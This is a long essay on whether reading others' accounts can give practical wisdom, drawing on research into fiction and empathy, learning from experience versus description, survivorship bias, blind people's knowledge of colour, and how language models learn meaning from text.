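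If wisdom includes acting on what one knows, a change in attitude isn't enough to make a reader wiser. In *The effect of narratives on attitudes toward animal welfare*, Petterson, Currie and colleagues (2022) had people read an invented story about a suffering monkey, then asked how much they cared about animals and whether they would donate to an animal charity. In an experiment with 363 participants, the invented story had no greater effect than a true story or a factual text about a monkey. In a smaller experiment with 121 participants, the invented story increased both concern and willingness to donate compared with a true story unrelated to animals.

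Petterson and colleagues tried to repeat that second result with 184 people and a story containing worse abuse, but found no benefit. In a final experiment, 290 people read a fictional or a nonfictional text about a monkey or a lizard. The fiction readers reported more concern for animals, whichever animal they had read about, but they were no more willing to donate. Similarly, a reader could presumably feel deeply sorry for a neglected old man in a novel and still not visit her own father more often.

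Children's stories give a clearer example of changed behaviour. In *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* (2014), Kang Lee, Victoria Talwar and colleagues had children aged three to seven play a guessing game. An adult told them not to peek at a toy and left the room. On returning, the adult read them a story and asked whether they had peeked. "Pinocchio" and "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" did not make the children more honest, but the tale of George Washington and the cherry tree did. In that story, young George admits to cutting down the tree and his father praises his honesty. When the researchers changed it to focus on the bad consequences of lying, it no longer made the children more honest.

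So the story worked when honesty was rewarded. The children may have learned something about honesty, or just guessed that this adult would be pleased with a confession. A later experiment by Larsen, Lee and Ganea (2018) suggests that children don't easily apply a moral learned in one setting to another. Young children shared more after a picture book about sharing when its characters were human, but not when the same story was about animals.

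### People who read a lot

Most of the experiments on adults assigned between 1,500 and 6,000 words, less than an hour's reading. Wimmer and colleagues found that longer assignments did not have larger effects. If fiction gave people practice in understanding others, more reading should help more. Perhaps a story only puts readers in the mood to think about other people for a few minutes, so they do slightly better on the next test. But few assignments were long enough to tell these explanations apart.

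Their analysis of lifetime reading doesn't necessarily settle the matter, though it covers over 30,000 people. Many of the studies estimated how much people had read by asking which names on a list belonged to authors. Half the names were fake, to discourage exaggerating. People who had read more fiction did slightly better overall, with a correlation of 0.16, compared with 0.09 for nonfiction.

But the strongest links by far were with verbal ability and general cognitive ability, and the links with empathy and understanding other people's mental states were tiny. Differences in how much fiction people read account for only about 1% of the differences in their empathy. Moral thinking was the only outcome without a statistically significant link, although the estimated size of the link was about the same as for understanding mental states.

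It is also unclear what causes what. People who are good with words probably enjoy novels more, and education may increase both reading and test scores. Wimmer and colleagues did not adjust for such factors. They point out that reading fiction is linked to verbal ability in the correlational studies but not in the experiments, which may mean that verbally able people choose fiction rather than gain their ability from it.

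*Testing correlates of lifetime exposure to print fiction following a multi-method approach* (Wimmer, Currie, Friend and a further colleague, 2021) reports two studies that found less evidence that fiction changes readers. In the first, of 150 students, those who had read more fiction did no better on tests of social or moral thinking. The second compared people aged 50 to 80 who were experts in fiction, experts in nonfiction or infrequent readers. The fiction experts were more creative than the others, and both kinds of expert had more general knowledge than the infrequent readers. But the fiction experts were no better at understanding people, which is roughly what Posner would have predicted from the professors of literature he knew.

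The groups were small, and the tests didn't measure wisdom. Someone might become much better at deciding what to do about an ageing parent and still get the same score for interpreting animated triangles. The evidence makes it unlikely that ordinary novel reading greatly improves people's empathy in general. We can conclude much less from it about someone like the daughter, who reads a hundred accounts of a decision she is about to make.

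### Testing for wisdom

A more useful experiment would study people in her position. Researchers could recruit adults whose parents had recently been diagnosed with dementia, and randomly assign some to spend a year reading memoirs and novels about families like theirs and others to spend the same amount of time reading factual guides to dementia and care. Some of the first group could also work out each decision for themselves before reading on, to test whether this practice helps further.

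The tests should resemble what the daughter has to do. Participants could watch an unedited video of a family discussing a move and write down whatever seemed important, without a list of options. The researchers would compare these notes with what the family members later said they had felt. Participants could also predict what would upset their own parent over the next month, while the parent could still say whether they were right. Then they could judge an invented case, explain their judgement, and reconsider it after the researchers changed one detail.

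The researchers would have to follow the families for at least another year or two. Interviewers who didn't know what anyone had read could find out whether the family had considered the parent's wishes fairly, how the parent was doing, and whether the family had changed its plans when something went wrong. The researchers couldn't score people simply on whether they had moved their parent, since either choice might be wise.

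Random assignment would largely answer McGregor's worry that too much else happens to readers over the years, because illnesses, divorces and lost jobs should affect both groups about equally. Those events would still make the results noisier, so the experiment would need many people. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 would require about 800 in each group. Fewer might be enough if a year of reading about one's own problem has a larger effect than one short story.

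Some participants would stop reading, and some in the other group would buy the memoirs themselves. The researchers could also give the same tests to people who had already moved one parent and now had to decide about the other. If a year of reading made little difference, it would help to know whether the experience of moving a parent made much more.

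## One lived life against many recorded ones

People who have moved a parent into care often say that nobody who hasn't done it can understand. They may be right about how it feels. But wisdom also requires correcting one's judgement in light of results and acting on it, and it is less clear that moving one parent teaches this. A woman who has moved her mother has seen one result in great detail and will probably never forget it. The daughter, by contrast, has read about a hundred results and could read about thousands. Psychologists and economists have compared these ways of learning, though mostly for decisions much simpler than hers.

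### Clicking and being told

Doctors and parents sometimes disagree about vaccination even though they know the same facts. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a vaccine after which about one child in 14,000 has a seizure. The parents and the doctor have both read this figure, but the doctor has also vaccinated a great many children and has probably never seen a seizure follow. Hertwig and colleagues suspected that people give rare events less weight when they learn about them from experience, as the doctor has.

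In one experiment, 100 students in Haifa chose between pairs of options for real money. Half read a description of each pair, such as an 80% chance of 4 points against 3 points for certain. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could click each as often as they liked, for free, to see what it might pay before choosing one to play for real. In this example, 36% of the students who read the description chose the gamble, compared with 88% of those who sampled the buttons. Across six such problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

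The clickers chose as if rare outcomes mattered less than they should, and the readers as if they mattered more. One reason for the clickers' choices is that they stopped early, typically after about 15 clicks in total. In one problem, a button paid 32 points one time in ten, and 18 of the 25 students who tried it never saw it pay anything. The clickers also relied heavily on what they had seen last. The second half of their clicks predicted 75% of their choices, and the first half only 59%.

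In the first example the gamble paid more on average, so experience led to better choices. But on average across all six problems, the readers picked the better-paying option about 51% of the time and the clickers about 41%. In one problem, which resembles many real decisions about safety, the students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a one in ten chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average, but 72% of the clickers took it, compared with 36% of the readers. All twelve clickers who had seen the big loss less than one time in ten took the gamble.

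Later experiments found a smaller gap. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, combined 80 datasets with more than 70,000 choices. On its simplest measure, the gap averaged 9.7 percentage points. It was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure thing, and it almost disappeared when both options were gambles. Small samples were the main cause. When people decided for themselves when to stop clicking, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of cases. But a gap remained even when people happened to see each outcome about as often as its probability predicted.

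Wulff and colleagues also found evidence in favour of experience. People who had seen every possible outcome chose the option that had paid better in their own sample 66% of the time, while people who read descriptions chose the option with the higher average payoff only 55% of the time. This is partly because small samples exaggerate the difference between two options, which makes the choice look easier. Still, people seem to find it easier to use odds they have experienced than odds they have read. Hertwig and colleagues mention a study in which doctors made good use of a disease's frequency when they knew it from their own patients, but not when they read it as a number. Schulze and Hertwig's *A description–experience gap in statistical intuitions* connects the same difference to the puzzle of why babies seem to be better intuitive statisticians than adults.

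So the clickers used their evidence fairly well, but their evidence was worse than the readers'. Neither group did quite what the daughter does. The readers learned the exact odds, which no memoirist can tell her. Reading a hundred accounts one at a time is more like clicking on a button, except that other people did the clicking. She could make the clickers' mistakes, by stopping before she reaches an account of something rare or by giving too much weight to the one she read last.

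The people who sampled by clicking weren't living through anything either. They lost no money on what they saw, and it might have affected them more if they had.

### Twice the weight

In *The tree of experience in the forest of information*, Simonsohn, Karlsson and colleagues (2008) gave all participants the same information and varied only whether it came from a game they had played. In their first experiment, 72 Swedish students played in sessions of twelve, divided into groups of four. Each player picked a number from 1 to 7. Everyone earned most if the whole group picked 7, but a player who picked a high number lost money if anyone else in the group picked a low one. After each of the ten rounds, everyone in the session saw all twelve choices, and a computer shuffled the groups.

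Because the shuffling was random, a low number in another group was just as good a warning as a low number in a player's own group. But players responded about twice as strongly to their own group. Simonsohn and colleagues estimate that a player who gave everyone's choices equal weight would have earned about 82 crowns on average, instead of 73.

To test whether the players simply had not been looking at the other groups, Simonsohn and colleagues had 54 people at MIT play a game in pairs, in which each player could cooperate or take advantage of the other. Afterwards the players remembered quite accurately how often people in other pairs had taken advantage, but only their own last partner's move had made a statistically significant difference to their next one. In a third experiment, players had to write down everyone's moves after every round, and the result was the same.

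In these games, personal experience led players to give some events more weight and made their judgement worse. This also counts against learning from reading, because it suggests that people can take in what happened to others, remember it accurately and still not act on it. The daughter may know that thirty writers regretted waiting, and wait anyway because her father was fine the last time he fell. The players' behaviour fits Polybius's admission that our own errors teach us more strikingly than other people's.

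Outside the laboratory, it often makes sense to give one's own experience extra weight. How the daughter's father coped with a week in hospital is probably a better guide to how he would cope in a care home than how a stranger coped. Simonsohn and colleagues removed this advantage by shuffling the groups.

Experience also doesn't always have a stronger effect. In their review of earlier research, Simonsohn and colleagues report good evidence that people who have been through a natural disaster prepare better for the next one, but none that people who have had a car accident become more likely to wear a seat belt. They also describe an experiment by Olsson and Phelps in which some people received electric shocks after seeing a signal, while others only watched someone else receive them. When the signal appeared again, the watchers' skin reacted almost as strongly as that of those who had felt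 the shocks.

### People who lived through a crash

Economists have found a similar effect in people's savings. In *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel (2011) used surveys of American households from 1960 to 2007 and found that people who had lived through bad years for the stock market were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own shares. Those who did own shares put less of their money into them. These patterns held even after Malmendier and Nagel allowed for age, the year of the survey and other differences between households.

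The effect was large. *Depression Babies and Risk-Taking* (Gorman, 2009) summarises an earlier version of the research, which covered the years from 1964. Malmendier and Nagel compared households at the 90th and 10th percentiles of the returns they had lived through. Those at the 90th were about 10.6 percentage points more likely to own shares, when only 28.5% of the population did.

The bad years probably hadn't improved anyone's judgement of the market. Two people investing in 1975 face the same market, and either can look up what happened in 1929. If one of them expects lower returns because she lived through the crash, at least one of them is misjudging the evidence. But she may also have learned that she can't sleep when she is losing money, while the other investor doesn't yet know how he would react. That would be a good reason for her to own fewer shares. Malmendier and Nagel found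 that people who had lived through low returns were also more pessimistic about future ones, so self-knowledge probably isn't the only reason such people own fewer shares.

Surveys can't rule out that generations differ in other ways. Lejarraga, Woike and Hertwig (2016), in *Description and experience*, therefore assigned 200 people at random to different experiences of the same market. Each month, participants divided an imaginary portfolio between a savings account and shares, whose returns came from the Spanish stock market between 1999 and 2013. Their pay depended on how well they did. Some participants invested through the crash at the start, while others joined after it and never knew about it. Two more groups joined much later and studied a graph of past prices, which included the crash for one group but not for the other.

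Lejarraga and colleagues compared all four groups over the last 73 months. People who had seen the crash on a graph held 37% of their money in shares, and people whose graph left it out held 38%. Those who had invested through the crash held 22%, compared with 27% for those who joined after it. That difference could have been due to chance, but a second experiment with 161 people gave a clearer result. It inverted the market so that it began with a boom. People who had invested through the boom later held 25% in shares, and people who had missed it held 16%. As with the crash, seeing the boom on a graph made little difference.

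A line on a graph is about the least moving way to learn of a crash, and a grandfather's story about losing the shop might affect people more. The experiments also don't show whether it was wiser to hold 22% or 37%. A follow-up, *What makes depression babies different* (Lejarraga, Woike and Hertwig, 2024), found that people's risk-taking was related to how they felt about risk but not to what they expected from the market, though it couldn't establish a clear cause. If that is right, living through a crash may change how people feel about risk more than what they know. Similarly, a woman whose mother had a terrible first month in a home might never consider one for her father, even though she has learned nothing about him.

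### Does hardship make people wiser?

Investing is a small part of life, and many people would say that illness and loss have taught them more important things. In surveys of adults who have been through something bad, often more than half say they have grown in some way. But Bonner, Hankin and colleagues (2025), in *Growth following adversity is rare*, point out that when researchers measured people before and after a bad event, the growth people reported was unrelated to the growth the researchers measured.

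Bonner and colleagues followed 682 American children and adolescents for three years. Children and their parents rated the child's self-control and emotional stability, while independent raters scored how much adversity each child had faced. Children who had faced more adversity at the start didn't develop any faster than others, and those whose lives got harder tended to develop less. A minority grew anyway, and Bonner and colleagues think people believe that hardship builds character because they notice this minority and overlook everyone else.

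People often need self-control to act on their judgement, but it isn't wisdom. In *None the wiser*, Dorfman, Moscovitch and colleagues (2020) studied wisdom more directly, repeatedly examining over a year how wisely people reasoned about adverse events in their own lives, such as money trouble, conflicts and serious trauma. They found little evidence that people's reasoning improved, and some evidence that it got worse in those with health problems. A year may be too short for wisdom to develop, but the result counts against the idea that suffering is enough to produce it.

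How people think about what has happened to them may matter more. Among people reflecting on social conflicts, those who relived the event through their own eyes reasoned less wisely as the year went on, while the reasoning of those who viewed it from a distance changed little. According to PsyPost's *Longitudinal study examines the effects of adversity on wise reasoning* (2022), stepping back helps people see the bigger picture, while reliving an event tends to narrow their thinking and upset them.

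*More on the MORE Life Experience Model* (Weststrate and Glück, 2017) draws a related distinction between two kinds of reflection found in interviews about difficult events. In exploratory processing, people try to work out what an event means and what they can learn from it. One participant, whose son was born with severe mental disabilities, called him "my greatest teacher" and was still learning from him. In redemptive processing, people turn a bad event into a good one and feel that it is over. A cancer survivor, for example, talked about having a very positive attitude. Wiser people did more exploratory processing, but redemptive processing was not linked to wisdom. *Wisdom and Meaning in Emerging Adulthood* (Webster, Weststrate and colleagues, 2017) reports the same pattern in memories of stressful events.

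These are only correlations, and people who are already wise may be more inclined to explore. But if exploring does make people wiser, it isn't clear that the hardship has to be their own. A reader can ask what a stranger's bad year meant without first having to step back from it. But she has less reason to ask. Someone who has had a disastrous move can hardly avoid thinking about it for months, while the daughter can stop thinking about the chapter when she finishes it.

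The distinction gives her another reason to prefer writers who are still trying to understand what happened over those who have accepted it.

### Using other people's results

There is also evidence that people can learn well from others. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Daniel Gilbert and colleagues used speed dates to test something like Harman's claim that testimony can show whether an experience is worth having. Women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute date with a man. Some saw his photograph and a profile he had written, so they could imagine meeting him. Others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him.

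The women who had only a stranger's rating made errors about half as large. Yet most of the women believed that the profile was the better guide. Here too, people undervalued what happened to somebody else, and relying on the profile would have made them less accurate about their own feelings.

The daughter could use this result when she visits a home. She might do better to ask a few residents who are like her father whether they are happy there than to look at the garden and imagine him sitting in it. But five minutes with a stranger is a much simpler experience than moving house with dementia, and the women were probably more alike than two old men chosen at random.

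In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (2013), KC, Staats and Gino analysed about 6,500 operations by 71 heart surgeons using a new technique. The surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but more from their colleagues' failures than from their colleagues' successes. The explanation may be that surgeons want to excuse their own failures, and can blame a death on the patient's condition or bad luck, but have no such motive to excuse a colleague and so look for the mistake.

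If so, people are worst placed to understand the failures they most need to learn from, which may be why readers sometimes see a memoirist's mistake before she does. However, the surgeons weren't relying on testimony alone, and nobody could become a surgeon just by reading about all 6,500 operations. The surgeons were already operating every week, so they could relate a colleague's mistake to their own work.

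People sometimes learn more by watching than by doing, even when they have no such training. Simonsohn and colleagues describe an experiment by Schotter and Merlo in which some people repeatedly attempted a task with one correct answer while others watched. When everybody then tried a similar task for more money, the watchers did better. Schotter and Merlo suggested that the players had thought only about what they were earning, while the watchers also considered what would have happened if the players had chosen differently.

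None of these results is about wisdom as a whole, which is much harder to measure. *Wisdom and value orientations* describes a well-known method from a group in Berlin. Participants think aloud about a problem, such as what a person could consider and do when he realises he hasn't achieved what he once wanted to. Trained raters then score a transcript for knowledge about life and how to deal with it, awareness of how circumstances differ, tolerance of other people's values, and recognition of uncertainty.

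Ursula Staudinger and Paul Baltes used this method in *Interactive Minds* (1996) to test whether other people make us wiser. Some participants discussed the problem with someone they knew well and then had time to think alone before answering. Others only imagined discussing it with somebody. Both groups scored almost one standard deviation higher than people who answered in the usual way. This is a large effect, several times the average effect of reading fiction in the experiments that Wimmer and colleagues combined.

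The people who imagined a conversation received no new information, so they must already have known, roughly, what a sensible friend would say and hadn't thought of using it. This suggests that people can store other people's perspectives and consult them later. A reader who knows a memoirist's mind well enough can go beyond the fixed answers Plato complained of in books and imagine the rest of the conversation, which may do her good even if she gets some of it wrong. But the test scores only what people say about an imaginary person's problem, so Whitcomb's depressed man might score very well and still not leave his room.

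### What numbers buy

One clear advantage of reading over living is that there is so much more to read about. Suppose that in one move out of 200, the care home gets a new resident's medicines dangerously wrong. A social worker who has arranged 50 moves has a lot of experience. If the moves are independent of each other, the chance that she has never seen this mistake is

(199/200)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78.

So about 78% of social workers with that much experience will never have seen the mistake. Many of them may honestly tell families that it doesn't happen, like the doctor who has never seen a vaccinated child have a seizure. A social worker would need to arrange about 600 moves to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

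A record of 10,000 moves will contain about 50 such mistakes, and the number will rarely fall below 35 or rise above 65 by chance. Someone who reads the record can estimate the risk quite well. She can also compare the 50 cases with each other. If half of them happened on a Friday afternoon, when the pharmacy was about to close, she has learned something useful that nobody could have learned from a single case.

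The daughter's hundred accounts are not enough to reliably warn her about this mistake. Even if every writer who met it reported it, there is about a 61% chance that none of the accounts mentions it. But they are enough to cover common problems. If one parent in ten stops eating after a move, she can expect to read about it roughly ten times, whereas someone who has moved one parent has probably not seen it.

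More reading therefore solves the problem of small samples better than any single life could. It helps less with comparing two choices. Ten thousand accounts will include many families who moved a parent early and many who waited, whereas a single life shows only one of the two. But the parents who were moved early were probably more ill, so if they died sooner, the move may not have been the reason. Another 10,000 accounts would have the same problem, unless the writers described their parents' health well enough for a reader to compare parents who were similarly ill.

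### Failures that nobody writes up

Reading more accounts also doesn't help if people write about some outcomes more often than others. Suppose 30% of families who try to keep a parent at home fail, meaning the attempt ends in an emergency. Suppose also that one in ten of the families who succeed writes about it, but only one in thirty of those who fail does, because they are ashamed or exhausted. Out of 10,000 families, 7,000 succeed and write 700 accounts, while 3,000 fail and write 100. A reader who finds all 800 accounts will see a failure rate of 12.5% instead of 30%.

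If there were ten million families, she would have 800,000 accounts to read, and 12.5% of them would still describe a failure. The usual margin of error would shrink from a little over two percentage points either way with 800 accounts to less than a tenth of a point, so she would be more confident in an estimate that was still less than half the true figure. Anything else that learns from the record, including a language model, has the same problem.

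Jerker Denrell made this argument about business in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). People who want to know how to run a company study the ones that still exist, which leaves out most of those that failed. Denrell argues that this makes risky practices look better than they are.

For example, suppose 100 companies follow a cautious plan and each makes a profit of 4 million. Another 100 follow a bold plan, and half of them make 10 million while the other half lose 4 million and close. The bold plan makes 3 million on average, so it is worse. But anyone who studies only the surviving companies will find that the bold ones make 10 million and the cautious ones make 4 million, and may write a book recommending boldness. A reader who followed its advice would choose the worse plan, even though every story in the book was true.

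Something similar could happen with families. Looking after a parent at home with almost no help is a bold plan, and the families for whom it works may be more likely to write memoirs about it. But missing accounts can also make things look worse than they are. People often post on carers' forums because they are desperate, and a daughter whose father settled in happily may never visit one again. The reader doesn't know how large the error is and may not know its direction.

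If she did know that successful families were three times as likely to write, she could correct for it by counting each failure three times, which gives 300 failures to 700 successes, or 30%. But she can't get that ratio from the memoirs, however many she reads. Someone has to have counted the families who didn't write, for instance in a study that recruited families before their outcomes were known and then followed all of them. Reading a ten-page report of such a study might give her the ratio.

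Living doesn't entirely avoid the problem. A person knows about her own failures whether or not anybody writes them down, but her choices determine which results she sees. Suppose the daughter tries a week of respite care, in which her father stays at a home while she rests, and he hates it. She will probably not try again, so she won't find out if it was just a bad week. If it had been an unusually good week, she would have tried again and soon learned that it wasn't typical. Denrell and James March called this the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark that a cat who has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. People who learn only from their own experience can therefore become too pessimistic about anything that once went badly, and other people's accounts are a good remedy.

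### Too obvious to mention

Writers also leave out what they think everyone knows. A memoirist describes the evening her father climbed out of a window but not the two hundred evenings when he watched television and went to bed. She won't explain that old people feel the cold, or that getting somebody into a car takes a long time. Someone who had read only memoirs might expect life with dementia to be far more eventful than it is, and might not allow enough time to help a parent into the car.

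Reading more memoirs doesn't help much if all the writers leave out the same things for the same reason. Other kinds of writing are more useful because they include things that memoirists think are too obvious to mention. People explain these things when they write for someone who doesn't know them yet, such as a new care assistant or a ten-year-old whose grandmother keeps forgetting his name. People also write about things they usually take for granted when those things go wrong. For example, reviews of a care home rarely mention a working lift, but several will complain if it is broken.

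All of these records leave out habits that carers don't notice they have and skills, like the wheelwright's, that they couldn't explain if they tried. People with late dementia don't write at all. Even from a perfect record, the daughter could learn only what usually happens to people like her father, not which of them he is like.

She could fill many of the other gaps by spending a day at the home, where she would hear how loud the dining room is and see how long people wait when they ring for help. That would take much less time than reading another hundred accounts. She fills in the rest of what writers leave out without noticing that she is doing it. When a memoirist says that her father refused to get out of the bath, the daughter reading it knows that the water was getting cold, because she has been in a bath herself. A reader who had never felt cold water, or anything else, would have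 to work that out from what people have written about baths.

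## How far words alone can go: blind speakers, outsiders and text-trained models

People blind from birth have to learn about colour from words, since they can't hear it or touch it, though nobody has ever had to learn everything that way. The philosopher John Locke thought learning about colour from words was hopeless. In a passage from 1690, which *Aligning sensations* quotes, a studious blind man puzzles over his books and his friends' explanations until he announces that he understands what scarlet is, and that it is like the sound of a trumpet.

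Locke made fun of a blind man who said scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet, but it isn't a bad answer. Sighted people do call red a loud colour, so the man had learned something true about scarlet, though not what it looks like.

### What blind people know about appearance

Much of the modern research comes from a group led by the neuroscientist Marina Bedny at Johns Hopkins University. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults to sort 30 animals, named on cards, by shape, skin texture and colour. The correlation between the two groups' sortings (1 is perfect agreement) was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour.

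This is surprising, because colour is the easiest of the three to put into words. Sighted participants described each colour pile in a word or two, mostly the same words, while their descriptions of the shape piles were long and varied. If blind people mainly remembered what sighted people had told them, they should have done best on colour.

Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that ostriches are birds can work out that they have feathers. The mistakes fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants thought hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Asked which of a wolf, a gorilla and a bear was the odd one out, sighted people usually picked the wolf, because the other two have similar shapes, while blind people usually picked the gorilla. But knowing that a shark is a fish was more useful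 than knowing what one looks like. Sharks have scales that are too fine to see easily, and 55% of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, compared with 20% of the sighted.

Colour is harder to infer, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white and have little else in common. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero Melis (2019) argued in a reply to Kim and colleagues that the way sighted people talk is a poor guide to animals' typical colours. Presumably people rarely mention that a polar bear is white, just as memoirists rarely mention that old people feel the cold.

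But blind people understand a good deal about how colour works. According to the National Eye Institute (2021), a later study by Bedny's group found that they know two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers. Blind people's answers correlated with sighted people's at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 between two sighted groups.

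Blind and sighted participants both gave more colours to objects that need them. A sighted participant explained that the fairy-tale books in her house were colourful, while a blind participant said that such books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention. The blind participant's explanation is better because it also applies to toys and cereal boxes neither of them has come across. Hills describes a similar ability to take the reason for one moral verdict and apply it to a new case.

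The knowledge of colour that blind people lack may be detectable in the brain. *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (Wang, Men and colleagues, 2020) compares how blind and sighted people store knowledge of colour. It finds one form that both groups have, which doesn't depend on ever having seen anything, and another that depends on having seen colours.

Learning from words alone may also affect how people use their knowledge. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which blind people were less likely than sighted people to consider colour when judging how similar objects were, even if they could correctly say that bananas are yellow. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that early blind people think red is heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though the association is weaker for them. So people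 may be able to recall a fact they learned from words when asked, but be little influenced by it otherwise. This would be a serious weakness in a carer who had learned from books that her father might be frightened but didn't consider it when looking after him.

Blind people are only a partial model of a reader who has never felt anything. They have only bronze knowledge, in Cath's sense, of what it is like to see red, but they know very well what it is like to be surprised, bored or pleased by a present. They can draw on this when thinking about why someone would make a toy colourful.

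### The sociologist who passed for a physicist

Harry Collins, a British sociologist, spent decades among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. He never built a detector, but he learned to discuss the work with them almost as a colleague. He and Robert Evans call this *interactional expertise*, meaning fluency in the language of a specialism without the ability to practise it. They call the practitioners' ability *contributory expertise*. Someone with interactional expertise can follow an argument about a new problem, raise a sensible objection and get the jokes.

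Collins and Evans test whether someone can talk like a practitioner without being one, using an imitation game adapted from Alan Turing's. A practitioner puts written questions to another practitioner and to a pretender, and a judge has to say which is the real practitioner. In 2006, *Nature* reported on a game in which Collins, as the pretender, and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same seven questions. Of the nine researchers who compared the answers, seven couldn't tell who was the physicist, and the other two thought it was Collins.

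Collins, Evans and their colleagues also asked colour-blind people to pretend that they saw colours normally. Judges found them hard to catch, but had much less trouble catching people with normal vision who pretended to be colour-blind. This is probably because colour-blind people have spent their whole lives among people who talk about colour, whereas few people with normal vision have spent much time listening to the colour-blind. People without perfect pitch were also bad at pretending to have it, presumably because people who have it don't talk about it much.

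Interactional expertise seems to strongly support learning from testimony, though Collins and Evans think people acquire it through conversation, not through reading. They rank someone who has only read the research papers well below someone who has spent time with the researchers. Collins's example is a 1996 paper in which Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the field, claimed new evidence for gravitational waves. A reader who found it in the journal would have taken it for a serious contribution, but Collins knew from talking to physicists that almost nobody had read it.

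The daughter has the same problem with her hundred accounts. A memoir might recommend a way of calming an agitated parent that experienced carers gave up on years ago, and she couldn't learn that from the memoir. The carers' forums should be better, because people there reply to each other and she can ask questions.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted that anyone could fully master the language of a practice without taking part in it bodily. Collins answered with the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who had been blind from birth and had never been able to use her hands. She had learned about the world largely from what people read and told her, and Sacks found her eloquent and very well informed. Her case is good evidence that fluency requires much less practical involvement than Dreyfus supposed. It is weaker evidence about a learner with no body, because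 Madeleine had been hungry and tired and had relied on other people all her life.

In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), Collins grants that language models have become startlingly good with language, but argues that learning from the internet is not the same as growing up in a society. Children absorb a sense of what is honest or decent from the people around them before they learn most other things, whereas a model learns from text first and its developers then try to correct its values. Collins thinks this is why models could produce fabrications as fluently as facts. He allows that future systems might get something equivalent to a childhood.

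Collins's own test seems more favorable to the models than his theory is. If physicists couldn't tell a model's answers from a colleague's, the model would have the same claim to interactional expertise that he had in 2006. He could reply that a few written questions won't show whether the model can identify the papers everyone ignores. That's fair, but it also applies to him, and the remedy is to ask more questions.

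### What models pick up from text

Psychologists can compare models with people in more detail by having both rate words. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used human ratings of about 4,442 words. Some questions were about feelings or mental pictures, such as how exciting a flower is or how easy it is to imagine. Others were about the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, or movement, such as how much they experience it by moving their torso.

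Xu and colleagues put the same questions to four models and tested whether each model agreed with individual people at least as much as people agreed with each other. GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had learned from text alone, did so on 6 of the 14 comparisons that didn't involve the senses or movement and on none of the 22 that did. GPT-4, which Xu and colleagues count as having also learned from images, did so on all seven comparisons that didn't involve the senses or movement, four of the six about the senses and two of the five about movement.

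The advantage of images is uncertain, because GPT-4 was a better model than GPT-3.5 in other ways too. Hauptman and colleagues used an early version of GPT-4 as their example of a model trained only on text, so researchers don't agree about which models can test what is learned from text alone. But the order of difficulty makes sense, because people write constantly about what excites or upsets them and hardly ever about what their torso is doing. This order suits practical wisdom, since the daughter needs to know about shame and fear more than about posture.

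However, a model that can rate a feeling when asked may not think of it unprompted. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a task that psychologists had already given to people. For each of 293 abstract words, such as "justice", the models listed four things that came to mind. They listed more word associations and fewer feelings than people did. The researchers then compared the kinds of things that models and people connected with each word. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and even the best model's answers correlated with people's at only 0.37, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97.

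When Chlapanis and colleagues asked models directly how strongly words relate to qualities such as emotion, morality and touch, the gap between models and people nearly closed. The best model reached 0.76, against about 0.89 for people, and larger models did better on this task. So the models had much of the information, but it didn't show up in their output unless they were asked for it. Similarly, the blind people knew that bananas are yellow but paid little attention to colour.

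It is hard to know how much this matters. A model given a single word and asked for its properties may answer like a dictionary, but it might readily mention fear if someone described an old man pushing a brochure away. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model that answers "How would he feel?" well would have brought up his feelings without being asked.

One of GPT-4's answers in Hauptman and colleagues' study also illustrates Aristotle's worry that novices merely use the proper language. When asked to explain its estimate for the instruction manual, the model began, "Most I've seen usually have a base color". The estimate was reasonable, but the text-only model had never seen a manual and had learned to talk like people who have.

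### A limit on what an utterance can convey

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, prove that there is a limit to how well anyone can recover what a speaker means from the words alone. They start from an identity in information theory. Let M be the meaning the speaker intends, U the utterance and C the context, which covers everything else that speaker and listener share. Then

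H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

The left side is a listener's uncertainty about the meaning after hearing only the words. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain if she also knew the context, and the second is the uncertainty that the context would remove.

Suppose the daughter's father says "I want to go home". He might mean his house, the village where he grew up, his bed, or just somewhere quieter. If the words leave all four equally likely, the listener's uncertainty is two bits. Someone who sees him covering his ears knows he wants quiet, so the context removes both bits. Cheng and Cotterell's theorem turns the uncertainty that remains without context into a ceiling on the accuracy of any listener who has only the words, here 25%. If he meant his bed 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, the ceiling would be 70%. Reading thousands of accounts could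 teach someone to guess "bed", but no amount of reading could raise her accuracy above 70%.

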